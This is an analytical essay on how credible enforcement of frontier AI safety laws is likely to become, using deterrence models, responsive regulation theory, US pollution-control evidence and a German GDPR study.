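# How enforcement credibility for AI safety law is likely to develop

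## What makes enforcement of a law credible, and the AI safety laws in question

Enforcement credibility is the extent to which regulated companies believe that an authority will find a breach of the law, pursue it and impose a serious penalty. It now matters in practice for artificial intelligence (AI) because the European Union, South Korea and the US states of California and New York have passed binding safety rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The oldest of these rules have applied only since August 2025, so developers have little experience to help them judge how strictly the rules will be enforced.

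Enforcement falls mainly to public authorities. The economists Polinsky and Shavell (2008) give the usual reason in *Law, Public Enforcement of*: private lawsuits work well when victims know who harmed them, as with a broken contract, but poorly when they do not, as with many breaches of safety and environmental rules. Members of the public cannot tell whether a developer skipped a risk assessment before releasing a model.

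### A belief held by companies

A law's credibility depends on what executives and their lawyers expect to happen, so the maximum fine and powers set out in the statute are a poor guide to it. Polinsky and Shavell argue that deterrence in general depends on the perceived chance and size of a sanction, which can be higher or lower than the real ones. An authority may keep its inspection rate secret in the hope that companies will overestimate it. When an authority hires more investigators, companies may take time to notice, and until they do the extra spending deters less than it should.

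Financial regulators use a similar idea. *Credible Deterrence In The Enforcement Of Securities Regulation* (2015), a paper by the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), calls deterrence credible when rational people who are considering misconduct decide against it because the prospect of detection and punishment outweighs the benefit. It adds that good laws will not deter anyone if nobody enforces them.

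Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, examined whether firms hear about penalties against other firms and respond to them. They picked eight penalties that the US Environmental Protection Agency had announced in the second half of 2000 and telephoned officials at 233 firms in the same industries and states. Interviewers described the offence and asked whether the official recognised the case. Only 42 percent did, but 89 percent could name some enforcement action against another firm, and 63 percent said their firm had taken some step towards compliance after hearing of one.

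Thornton and colleagues think that most of the firms already complied for other reasons, and that news of a penalty mainly reminded them to check their routines and reassured them that competitors who cut corners were punished, rather than frightening them into compliance. The researchers cite Chester Bowles, who ran US price controls in the Second World War, for the rule of thumb that 20 percent of people will obey any regulation, 5 percent will try to evade it, and the rest will go along as long as the 5 percent get caught. About 70 percent of the surveyed facilities had fewer than 100 employees, so we probably can't infer much from the low recognition rate about frontier developers, who are few, have large legal departments and watch one another closely. The reassurance effect seems more likely to apply to them, because a developer that delays a release to finish its safety tests falls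 behind a rival that does not, and so has reason to care whether the rival is penalized.

### The expected penalty

The standard way to quantify deterrence comes from a model that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), the reprint, treats breaking the law as an ordinary choice, in which people offend when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. The number of offences therefore falls as the probability of conviction or the severity of punishment rises. *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2000) surveys the large literature that followed. In the simplest version of the model, a company that is indifferent to risk compares its gain from a breach with the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

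Two additions make the model fit large corporate fines better. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime, describes the certainty of punishment as a chain of conditional probabilities, such as the chance of arrest and then the chance of conviction given arrest. For a company the important later link is the appeal. Nagin also notes that it always pays to postpone a fine, which is not true of every punishment (some people would rather get a prison term over with). With both additions, the expected penalty in today's money is:

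Expected penalty = p × q × F / (1 + r)^T

Here p is the chance that the authority imposes a sanction, q the chance that the sanction survives appeal, F the fine, r the company's yearly discount rate and T the number of years until it pays. A company that cares only about money will break the rule whenever it would gain more than this amount. This is called strategic noncompliance, a term that also covers meeting a rule only in form.

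The chance of a sanction, p, depends first on staff and information. In Becker's model, likewise, more spending on police, courts and equipment makes it easier to discover offences and convict offenders. In AI safety, the scarce resource is people who can evaluate a model and recognise a poor risk assessment. The chance of a sanction also depends on politics, because governments set the authority's budget and can ask it to hold back.

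Whether a fine survives appeal depends on the courts and on how clear the law is. Unclear law can also weaken deterrence by leading to fines for companies that complied. Polinsky and Shavell show that wrongful convictions reduce deterrence just as wrongful acquittals do, because deterrence depends on the difference between the penalty a company expects if it breaks the rule and the penalty it expects if it complies. If even careful companies stand a fair chance of a fine, they have less reason to be careful.

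Legislators set the ceiling on F, and the authority chooses a figure below it, often after negotiation. Polinsky and Shavell point out that settlements lower the expected penalty almost by definition, since a company would not otherwise agree to one. Settlements also leave fewer precedents, which keeps the law unclear for the next case. T depends on the length of the investigation, the speed of the courts and whether the company may withhold payment during an appeal. The discount rate depends on the company, and will be high for a fast-growing AI developer with profitable uses for its cash.

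### An invented example

Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €30 billion and the law allows fines of up to 3 percent of turnover, or €900 million. The company's lawyers put the chance of a sanction at 0.3 and the chance that it survives appeal at 0.7. They expect payment in six years and discount at 10 percent a year. Multiplying €900 million by 0.3 and 0.7 gives €189 million. Discounting over six years divides that by about 1.77, which leaves roughly €107 million, or 12 percent of the maximum. This assumes the authority imposes the maximum fine; if it imposed a third of that, the expected cost would be about €36 million.

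| Change to the example | Expected penalty today |
|---|---|
| None | €107 million |
| Chance of a sanction rises from 0.3 to 0.6 | €213 million |
| Every sanction survives appeal | €152 million |
| Payment comes after two years instead of six | €156 million |
| Discount rate falls from 10 to 5 percent | €141 million |
| Legislators double the maximum fine | €213 million |

A 10 percent rise in p, q or F raises the expected penalty by 10 percent, while a 10 percent cut in the waiting time raises it by about 6 percent. The inputs also differ in how far they can improve. Making a sanction certain would multiply the expected penalty by 3.3, to €356 million. Immediate payment would multiply it by 1.8, and certain success on appeal by 1.4. The fine is already at its legal maximum. In this example, then, the chance of a sanction can increase the expected penalty most, and an authority can try to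 raise that chance without new legislation.

Suppose that skipping a safety evaluation would bring the company's release forward by a few months and earn it an extra €200 million. An expected penalty of €107 million would not deter it. To deter it through the fine alone, legislators would have to raise the maximum to about €1.7 billion. Doubling the chance of a sanction would be enough under the existing maximum. Vague rules would weaken deterrence. If a company that complied still faced a 5 percent chance of the same sanction, breaking the law would add only about €89 million to its expected penalty, instead of €107 million.

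Becker's analysis contains an argument against spending to raise p, the probability of being caught. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the state can save money by catching very few and fining them enormously, because the expected fine stays the same. Legal maximums limit how far a legislature can take this. An authority that acts once a decade also gives companies very little basis for predicting enforcement.

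Research on crime also suggests that certainty deters more than severity. Nagin concludes that the certainty of *apprehension* is what deters, and that lengthening already long sentences does little. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect, and offending in Florida showed no clear drop at 18, when the harsher adult courts take over. But in a randomised trial on unpaid court fines, the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail strongly motivated people to pay.

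This does not apply directly to companies. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, a study of US facilities under the Clean Water Act, put hypothetical choices to environmental managers and found them equally sensitive to the size of a fine and to its likelihood. In Becker's terms, decision-makers who are indifferent to risk behave this way, which supports the simple multiplication in the formula. Answers to hypothetical questions are weaker evidence than conduct, but these suggest that large maximum fines do help deter companies. The case for raising p is therefore that it still has room to rise.

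### Costs that the formula leaves out

The largest omission is exclusion from a market. Polinsky and Shavell treat loss of the right to operate in a market, like imprisonment, as a sanction that removes the ability to do harm. If the invented company earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU, a six-month ban would cost it €3 billion in revenue. A 5 percent chance of such a ban is an expected loss of €150 million before discounting. The comparison with a fine is rough because revenue is not profit, but a small chance of a ban could plausibly matter as much to the company as a much larger chance of a fine. A ban would also hurt customers who rely on the model, so an authority has reason to hesitate, and the company has reason to doubt that the ban would be imposed.

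The risk to a company's reputation can also deter violations. Thornton and colleagues cite research in which corporate officials worried more about bad publicity, lost customers and suspicious regulators than about legal penalties. Nagin's review describes a similar effect in crime, where people can lose standing and work after an arrest, whatever the sentence. If companies are similar, a formal investigation harms them as soon as it opens, years before any fine is due. The company also has to pay lawyers and take up managers' and engineers' time, which it can't recover even if it wins.

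All these costs push the true figure above €107 million. Many managers also obey the law because they think they should. Thornton and colleagues report that compliance is much more common than deterrence theory predicts, even where enforcement seems unlikely. The formula is best used for the narrower question of whether the threat of a fine would deter a breach that brings a large gain if managers felt no such duty.

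### The laws on frontier models

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, have applied to new models since 2 August 2025 (WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog). The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor). California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), with maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 (Eichen,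 *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*), and the maximum fine for failing to label AI-generated output is 30 million won, about $20,400 (Ynetnews, *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*).

With the chances and delays from the invented example, a $1 million penalty has an expected cost to the company of about $119,000 in today's money, and the Korean fine about $2,400. A prosecutor in California can allege many violations at once, which strengthens deterrence somewhat. Still, for companies with revenues in the billions, only the European maximum fine is large enough to deter by itself. Elsewhere, most of the pressure has to come from publicity, legal costs and companies' wish to stay on good terms with governments.

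Political decisions have already changed several of the inputs. An amendment cut New York's maximum penalties by 90% from the original $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster. In South Korea, the ministry in charge will generally defer investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life, according to the US International Trade Administration. That puts p close to zero for most breaches in 2026. US state laws may also not last. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on a Senate draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. A developer deciding whether to comply with SB 53 has to consider that the law may no longer be in force by the time a case reaches judgment.

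### Data protection as the nearest precedent

Because the AI laws have so little history, the best source for estimates of p, q and T is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Like the AI Act, it sets its maximum fine as a share of worldwide turnover (4 percent for the most serious breaches) and imposes broad duties that authorities and courts must interpret case by case. Both laws apply to some of the same companies, with the same mismatch between the companies' legal budgets and those of the authorities. The GDPR has also produced more than eight years of decisions, appeals and payments.

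The two laws are less alike in who enforces them and against whom. The GDPR covers almost every organisation that handles personal data, and national or regional authorities share its enforcement. The AI Act's rules for the most capable models apply to a handful of developers, and the Commission's AI Office alone supervises them. The office could in principle monitor all of them, which no data protection authority can do with the organisations it oversees, and this is a reason to expect a higher p.

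Detection may well be harder, though. People who ask a company for their data and get no answer know that something is wrong and can complain. A neglected safety test leaves no one in that position, so the authority depends on documents, access to the model and insiders who talk. Polinsky and Shavell distinguish sanctions for a dangerous act, such as storing chemicals in a substandard tank, from sanctions for the spill that may follow. AI safety laws rely heavily on sanctions for the act. This helps when the possible harm exceeds what any company could pay, because a fine for the act can be smaller and still deter. But the authority may then have to show how dangerous the act was before anything has gone wrong, which can be difficult.

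Delay also does more damage in AI than the discount rate captures. A company that loses a data protection case after six years can often still be using the practice at issue, so an order to stop it has some effect. A frontier developer will have replaced the model several times by then, so an order would apply to a product it no longer sells.

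## Responsive regulation and its tests in US pollution control

Regulators deal with the same companies for years and can treat each one according to its record. The expected-penalty formula omits this because it treats a breach as one decision followed by one sanction. In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, the lawyer Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out a theory of how to respond to a company's record. Under responsive regulation, the regulator begins with persuasion and escalates to harsher sanctions only when a company does not cooperate.

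Ayres and Braithwaite's model of responsive regulation came at a good time because it offered something to two opposing camps. According to *Responsive regulation (2)* (2020), a post on a research blog, one camp at the time saw regulation as a drag on the economy and wanted drastic deregulation, while another thought big industry had captured the regulators and wanted stricter monitoring and enforcement. The model is still arguably the most influential in the field, according to *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*.

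### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite draw the regulator's options as a pyramid. In the best-known version, the regulator first advises the company and tries to persuade it to comply. If the breach continues, the regulator sends a formal warning, then imposes a civil fine, then seeks a criminal conviction, then suspends the company's licence and finally revokes it. The pyramid narrows towards the top because the regulator should need the harsher measures less often. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator returns to milder ones.

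Responsive regulation starts with persuasion partly because it takes little staff time, which leaves more for difficult cases. Many companies also break rules through ignorance or confusion and will fix the problem once someone points it out. If the regulator treats them as criminals, they may become defensive and share less information. That would be a serious problem for an authority that relies on developers' own documents, which is one argument for the EU AI Office's preference for dialogue.

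Persuasion depends on the threat of harsher sanctions. *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (Braithwaite, 2007) gives the example of a tax authority. Taxpayers know that it can use coercion, so education and persuasion are generally enough. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* calls such regulators "Benign Big Guns", who can speak softly because they carry big sticks, but adds that they also need smaller sticks. A regulator whose only sanction is to close a company will hardly ever dare to use it, and the company knows this. For the same reason, an authority that can ban an AI model still needs fines and orders below the ban.

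### The game behind the pyramid

In 1984 the political scientist John Scholz described regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each does better in any single round by cheating. The table gives invented yearly costs to a company, in millions of euros.

| | Regulator persuades | Regulator enforces to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | 3 | 8 |
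| Company evades | 0 | 6 |

In any one year, evasion costs the company less whatever the regulator does, and the regulator does better by enforcing to the letter because it then catches evaders. If they dealt with each other only once, the company would evade, the regulator would enforce strictly, and the company would pay 6 instead of the 3 that cooperation would have cost it.

Repetition changes this if the regulator plays tit for tat, starting with persuasion and then copying the company's last move. A company that always evades saves 3 in the first year and pays 3 extra in every later year. A company that has evaded still has a reason to comply, because the regulator then goes back to persuasion. Scholz assumed that companies are self-interested, while Braithwaite thinks that many want to obey the law, but both advise regulators to be tough when a company cheats and forgiving when it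 stops.

This works only if the regulator responds quickly enough. If it takes k years to react and the company's discount rate is r, always complying is cheaper than always evading only while (1 + r)^k is less than 2. The regulator therefore has about seven years at a discount rate of 10 percent and about three at 25 percent. At the 10 percent rate, a 15 percent chance each year that legislators repeal the law would cut the seven years to under three, because the company may never face the consequences of evading. A developer that expects a short technical lead to decide who wins the market would discount the future even more heavily.

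### Harrington's puzzle

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington drew attention to a puzzle in US pollution control. As the later paper *Regulatory dealing* describes it, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursues the violations it observes, and the expected penalty for those it does pursue is small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms comply much of the time.

Harrington answered that a regulator can sort firms by their record. It treats firms in good standing leniently and rarely inspects them. When it finds a violation, it moves the firm to a watched group that faces frequent inspections and higher fines. A watched firm that passes an inspection can return to good standing.

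Suppose a rule costs each firm €100,000 a year to obey, and the maximum fine is €120,000. Each year, inspectors visit 10 percent of the firms in good standing and put violators on the watch list without fining them. They also visit half of the watched firms and fine violators the full amount. A watched firm that never complies can expect to pay €60,000 a year, which is less than the cost of compliance, so the simple formula predicts that it will keep violating. But it will also stay on the list forever. If the firm values each year's costs at 90 percent of the previous year's, its expected fines add up to €600,000. Complying while on the list and violating while off it costs only about €297,000, because a watched firm that complies has an even chance each year of getting off the list.

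Firms on the watch list therefore comply. In the long run, one firm in six is on the list, and no firm pays a fine. If the regulator spread the same number of inspections evenly across all firms, the expected fine would be €20,000 and no firm would comply. But the five-sixths of firms not on the list still break the rule, which an authority responsible for dangerous AI capabilities could hardly accept.

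Researchers have since questioned how much of the puzzle Harrington's model explains. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, points out that Harrington assumed that firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs, and that his results may not hold without those assumptions. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, had people play the game in a laboratory and found that their compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts. *Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation, that the agency tolerates some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. Norwegian data suggest that the puzzle may be smaller than it seems, because minor violations there are common and largely unpunished, while serious ones are rarer and attract credible threats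 of harsh punishment.

### How violations can swamp a regulator

A watch list works only while inspectors can keep up with it. When many companies break a rule at once, each is less likely to be punished, because the regulator can pursue only a few. Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, a report on crime policy, calls this "enforcement swamping" and illustrates it with a car park. A thousand commuters can each pay $10 to park legally or risk a $30 ticket, and the only warden can write 100 tickets a day. If everyone parks illegally, the average fine is $3, so nobody has a reason to pay the $10 fee. Legal parking is also stable, because an offender is certain to get a ticket when everyone else parks legally. The tipping point is 300 illegal parkers, where the average fine equals the fee.

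The same mathematics applies to a small industry. In a hypothetical case, ten AI developers are under a duty that costs each of them €40 million a year, and an authority can fine two violators a year €100 million each.

| Developers breaking the rule | Chance of a fine for each | Expected fine | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | €100 million | Comply |
| 4 | 50% | €50 million | Comply |
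| 5 | 40% | €40 million | No difference |
| 8 | 25% | €25 million | Break the rule |
| 10 | 20% | €20 million | Break the rule |

If all ten developers break the rule at first, the authority could hire enough staff for five cases a year, which would raise the expected fine to €50 million. Once fewer than five developers were still breaking it, two cases a year would again be enough, and the extra staff could move to other work. So a temporary increase in capacity can have a lasting effect.

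The authority could also achieve general compliance with its existing staff by announcing that it will pursue the two largest developers first. Those two comply because they are now certain to be fined €100 million if they violate the law. This frees the staff to threaten the next two, and so on down the list. Kleiman and the policy researcher Beau Kilmer derived these results formally in 2009, and *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) summarises them under the name "dynamic concentration". Almost any order works, as long as the companies know it. If the authority spreads its attention evenly, perhaps to look fair, widespread violation can persist.

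Kleiman's evidence that this works outside the model comes from HOPE, a probation programme, and a police crackdown on drug dealing in High Point. Later trials of HOPE elsewhere had weaker results. In both HOPE and High Point, officials could see quite easily who had broken the rules, which an AI regulator often can't.

Because there are few frontier developers, a single announcement reaches all of them, but they can also coordinate. Kleiman concedes that a thousand commuters could overwhelm the warden by all parking illegally on the same day, but thinks they won't because they would have to plan it together. Ten developers could overwhelm a regulator without planning it together if their lawyers all read an unclear duty in the same convenient way.

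Kleiman thinks warnings alone can sometimes tip the industry into compliance, but that relying on them is dangerous, because a threat that an agency does not carry out makes its later threats, and those of other agencies, less believable. Persuasion at the base of the pyramid carries the same risk if the authority lacks the staff to escalate.

### What one fine does to other paper mills

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, tested whether companies learn from penalties against others. They studied 217 large pulp and paper mills under 23 US authorities between 1988 and 1996. The mills had to report their discharges of two common water pollutants every month, so the data included violations that the authorities had left unpunished. The records contain 423 violations but only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000, and 44 formal actions without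 a fine, such as orders and notices of noncompliance.

Shimshack and Ward estimated how a fine on one mill changed the chance that it and other mills in the same state would violate their limits, controlling for season, production capacity, inspections and lasting differences between mills. A fine reduced the probability of violations across the state by about 64 percent in the following year and 27 percent in the year after. The first-year reduction at the fined mill itself was 67 percent, and the additional effect was not statistically significant.

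A fine 10 percent larger reduced violations by only about another 1 percent, which suggests that mills learned mainly that their regulator was willing to fine at all. Formal actions without a fine had no detectable effect. The data included only 44 of these actions, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed, but the result is still some evidence that warning letters don't work by themselves.

Violations might have dropped even without the fines, because regulators may fine mills after an unusually bad spell that would soon have ended. The timing makes this less likely to be the main explanation, since bad spells in the data faded within about three months and the average fine came more than five months after the violation. Mills might also have started to under-report violations after a fine. Shimshack and Ward found no significant difference between reported compliance with and without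 an inspector present, though this test would miss a mill that cleaned up only for the visit.

The large percentages also start from a small base, since authorities found only a little over 2 percent of mills in violation in an average month. The estimate rests on few fines, from only eight of the authorities, and the effects ranged from 31 to 75 percent between states. It seems safe to conclude that a first fine can change the behaviour of a whole industry, and that the effect wears off unless more fines follow. It is less clear how far this applies to AI. A mill manager could compare a neighbour's discharge figures with his own and see what had led to the fine, whereas a developer that reads about a fine for an inadequate risk assessment may decide that its own assessment is better.

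### Escalating penalties for air pollution

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) examined the other half of the theory, that a regulator gains by treating repeat offenders more harshly. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA and state agencies classify each plant as compliant, a regular violator or a high priority violator. High priority violators face more inspections, larger fines and deadlines for repairs, and they leave that status only after resolving every outstanding violation.

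A Texas refinery, for example, had a period of minor violations before a wrongly closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals in 2011, which made it a high priority violator. When it had another minor release in 2012, the regulator doubled the fine because of that status. The refinery then made two investments in pollution control and monitoring, and returned to normal scrutiny in 2013.

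Blundell and colleagues had data on 107,705 plants from 2007 to 2013. Inspectors visited compliant plants in 8.5 percent of quarters, regular violators in 23.4 percent and high-priority violators in 39.6 percent. Fines averaged $40 a quarter for compliant plants, $610 for regular violators and $8,050 for high-priority violators. Regular violators paid a fine in fewer than 3 percent of quarters, so the lower levels of enforcement were lenient in practice.

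No regulator had removed the escalation ladder, so Blundell and colleagues simulated its removal. They estimated how much plant operators disliked fines, inspections and high priority status from their decisions about when to invest in cleaner equipment. They then calculated what the same plants would do if every violator faced the same fines and high priority status carried no burden of its own. With total fines unchanged, the share of high priority violators rose from 1.4 to 31 percent and pollution damage rose by 164 percent. Without escalation, the regulator would have had to raise average fines by 519 percent, from $320 to $1,980 per plant per quarter, to keep pollution damage at its original level.

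The benefit of escalation looks well supported, but its size is uncertain because the 90 percent confidence interval for the average fine runs from $1,465 to $6,750. Escalating further by doubling the fines for high priority violators would have cut the damage by only about 3 percent.

The simulation assumes that plants correctly anticipate how the regulator will act, a limitation that matters more for new laws. The EPA had been enforcing air pollution rules for decades by then, so the results show how much escalation helps a regulator that companies already believe. A new authority has to build that belief first, and the evidence from the paper mills suggests that imposing a fine does so better than sending a formal letter.

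### Criticisms and replies

Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, argue that besides whether a company cooperates, regulators have to respond to its attitudes and culture, the regulator's institutional setting, the way different tools interact, the performance of the whole regime, and changes in any of these. A company under pressure from competitors may pay little attention to the regulator's last move, however well the regulator plays tit for tat. Limited resources can also undermine the strategy. Baldwin and Black mention a government department that deployed its staff so inflexibly that it struggled to adjust its inspections.

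These are good reasons to adapt the pyramid, and the point about competition clearly applies to frontier AI. But the list is hard to use. An official can follow a ladder of sanctions, and a company's lawyers can predict the next step. If the regulator instead weighs every factor each time, companies will find its decisions harder to predict, and sanctions they cannot foresee do little to deter them.

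Another criticism is that regulators and companies may not behave as the theory assumes. Vibeke Nielsen and Christine Parker examined this in 2009 using evidence from Australian competition law. The theory requires officials to change their approach when a company does, and companies to notice and respond. The US pollution data support both links to some extent, since plants with worse records received more scrutiny under the Clean Air Act and mills reacted to fines. The data give less support to the idea that persuasion and warnings change behaviour on their own. On a page of his website titled *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite lists further studies as evidence that the approach is effective, including a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence. He is not a neutral judge of his own theory, but the review found more support for a mix of measures than for any single one.

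Gradual escalation also assumes that the regulator can safely wait for a second offence. Baldwin and Black think that it may have to go straight to the upper layers of the pyramid when the risk is potentially catastrophic. Tit for tat deters by threatening to punish the next breach, which is no use if the first does irreversible harm, as it might if a developer released a model that helps people make biological weapons. Braithwaite answers that starting at the base is only a presumption, which a regulator may set aside when the danger is grave.

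US air pollution control already makes such exceptions. Some violations, such as failing to obtain certain required permits, give a plant high priority status whatever its record. The Texas refinery entered that status because of one leak, after a history of only minor violations. An AI regulator could likewise use advice and warnings for late or incomplete paperwork, but impose an immediate fine or restriction when a company releases a powerful model without the required risk assessment. It would need to publish in advance which breaches lead to immediate penalties, because companies can't take account of an exception they don't know about.

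## German data protection authorities: one law, different budgets

A regulator needs staff for every step up the enforcement pyramid, so its budget should affect how seriously companies take its threats. This is hard to test by comparing countries, because their courts and political attitudes differ along with their budgets. Germany offers something closer to a natural experiment. Each of its 16 states has its own data protection authority, which enforces the GDPR there, and the state legislature sets that authority's budget. The authorities apply the same law and meet regularly to agree on how to interpret it. A firm answers to the authority of the state where it has its head office.

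In 2018 the budgets of Germany's state data protection authorities ranged from less than €0.25 to more than €1.50 per resident, with the highest in Berlin, Bremen and Hamburg. *Effective Regulation and Firm Compliance* (Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer, 2026) concludes that firms complied better in states with better-funded authorities, though the evidence for an effect of budgets is thin.

### Two duties in one privacy policy

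The GDPR requires a firm to tell people what it does with their personal data, including how long it stores the data and on what legal basis. An inspector can check these disclosures against a list. The firm must also write them in "clear and plain language", but there is no agreed test for that. An EU advisory body once recommended "readability testing" but did not name a measure, and the EU's Court of Justice has not settled the matter.

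Gambato and colleagues collected old versions of German privacy policies from the Internet Archive. They had 585,329 quarterly observations from 75,683 firms between early 2014 and mid-2021, with at least one policy per firm from before May 2018, when the GDPR took effect, and one from after. To measure readability they used the German version of the Flesch Reading Ease score, because several US states regulate insurance contracts with the English version:

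Readability = 180 − average words per sentence − 58.5 × average syllables per word

A text with 20 words per sentence and 2.1 syllables per word scores about 37, close to the average policy before the GDPR. Anything below 50 counts as difficult. (The German text of the GDPR itself scores 8.83.)

The disclosure estimates come from a longer paper by the same researchers, *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability* (Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato, 2024), which counted the topics in each policy and the words in passages likely to contain the required information. After the GDPR took effect, topics rose by about 50 percent and relevant words by almost 80 percent, controlling for firm size, market concentration, general yearly changes and lasting differences between firms. These percentages are approximations taken directly from logarithmic coefficients, and the exact conversions are about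 63 and 118 percent.

Readability fell by about 4 percent on the German Flesch score. It improved by 0.4 percent on a second index, which Gambato and colleagues chose because it best predicted which of two passages human readers found easier. They then tried 33 scores, of which 22 showed a decline and seven an improvement. If German authorities adopted the American insurance rules, fewer than three in ten policies would meet the equivalent of the Texas minimum. Only a few in a hundred would meet the stricter minimum from Massachusetts and Michigan, and that share shrank after 2018.

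Some of the decline may be due to longer policies, since firms had more to explain. But firms did not ignore the readability duty altogether. Ganglmair and colleagues found that firms with below-median readability before the GDPR improved by about 2 percent, while those above the median got worse by about 10 percent. The gap between the two groups had been fairly constant before then, which is evidence against a general drift towards the average.

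### Why firms met the checkable duty

Ganglmair and colleagues explain the difference with an inspection game. A firm has two duties, to provide the required information and to write it in readable language. The firm decides which duties to meet, and an authority decides which to inspect. Inspections sometimes miss a breach, and they overlook unreadable language more often than missing information. A well-funded authority can inspect both duties, while a poorly funded authority can inspect only one.

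Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unchallenged policy is worth 100 to a firm and that each duty costs 30 to meet. An inspection detects missing information 90 percent of the time and unreadable language 60 percent of the time, and a firm that is caught ends up with nothing. In the model, the poorly funded authority's best strategy is to inspect disclosure with 40 percent probability and readability with 60 percent probability.

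| Duties the firm meets | Firm's expected payoff if the authority inspects both | Firm's expected payoff if the authority inspects one |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | 40 |
| Disclosure only | 28 | 44.8 |
| Readability only | 7 | 44.8 |
| Neither | 4 | 28 |

Under the well-funded authority, the firm does best by meeting both duties, disclosure and readability. Under the poorly funded authority, it meets only one, and in equilibrium it picks disclosure 60 percent of the time. An authority that can afford only one inspection should check readability, the harder duty, more often than disclosure. If it always checked disclosure because that was easy, no firm would bother with readability.

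More money does not always help in this model. If each duty costs 40 instead of 30, a firm under the well-funded authority never writes a readable policy, while a firm under the poorly funded one still sometimes does. Ganglmair and colleagues get a more uniform prediction by supposing that a poorly funded authority does not check readability at all because it is so hard to judge. That seems plausible for an overworked office, but it is an added assumption.

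### The effect of budgets and of scrutiny

The estimated effect of budgets is small. In 2018 the state authorities' budgets ranged from about €5 to €44 per firm. Readability fell by an estimated 4.1 percent at €5 per firm and 3.3 percent at €44. The difference is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, and it does not appear on the second readability index. Budgets had no detectable effect on disclosure, as the researchers expected, because firms met that duty anyway.

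Two further details weaken the case for a budget effect. In the same regression, higher budgets went with slightly less readable policies before the GDPR, and the later gain offsets less than half of that. Readability also fell in every state, but it fell almost twice as much in Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, in the better-funded north-east, as in Rhineland-Palatinate, in the less well-funded south-west. Other differences between the states could explain this, but it is hard to see a strong budget effect in it.

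The evidence on scrutiny is somewhat better. Ganglmair and colleagues assumed that German authorities would concentrate on the industries that the British data protection authority had pursued most often between 2012 and 2018. Readability fell by 3.2 percent in the most heavily pursued industries and by 4.5 percent in those with no British cases. It fell most, by 4.8 percent, in industries with a medium number of cases, so the decline did not consistently shrink as the number of cases rose. Among firms in the information economy, the decline was about 1.5 percentage points smaller for each extra point on a five-point scale of how important personal data are to the industry.

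The evidence is observational, and the data include no German inspections or fines, so the researchers had to infer firms' expectations of enforcement from their industry and location. About 62 percent of the firms had fewer than ten employees, and only 2 percent had more than 250. Many of these small firms have probably never thought about their state authority's budget. Readability is also only a proxy for compliance, since a firm can raise its score by splitting its sentences and still mislead its customers.

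### Vague duties in AI law

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risk, which broadly means large-scale harm to public safety, health or society. Parts of this duty resemble disclosure, in that an official can see whether a developer has submitted a risk assessment, submitted it on time and covered the expected dangers. Judging whether the developer looked hard enough for those dangers, and whether its safeguards work, is more like judging readability.

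If developers respond as the German firms did, their safety documentation will grow faster than the quality of the work behind it, because they are likely to be sanctioned for a missing document but unlikely to be sanctioned for a poor one. Strategic noncompliance would then mostly consist of paperwork that looks thorough, and a regulator that counted documents would mistake it for success.

Frontier developers should respond to enforcement more strongly than the average German firm. Large firms showed the strongest readability response in the study, and a company that trains one of the world's most capable models has little reason to expect the AI Office to overlook it. However, even the most heavily scrutinised industries got worse on the main score, though more slowly than the others.

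An authority could also make a vague duty checkable by setting a minimum, as Texas does for insurance contracts. For AI, this might be a list of evaluations that every developer has to run before a release. A fixed list raises the chance of detecting a breach, but a developer can prepare for the listed tests and neglect a danger that the list omits. So minimum standards probably work best alongside inspections of the judgments that no list covers. In the inspection game, too, a short-staffed authority should put most of its effort into what is hardest to check.

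### How long the money took to arrive

Governments across the EU gave their data protection authorities more money for the GDPR, but the build-up took years. Budgets grew by 49 percent and staff by 42 percent between 2016, when the EU adopted the law, and 2019, according to a Commission report described in Insurance Journal's *Ireland, Luxembourg Lag in Support for Policing EU Data Privacy Compliance* (2020). Brave's *Europe’s governments are failing the GDPR* (2020) reports that yearly budget growth peaked at 24 percent in 2019 and slowed to 15 percent in 2020.

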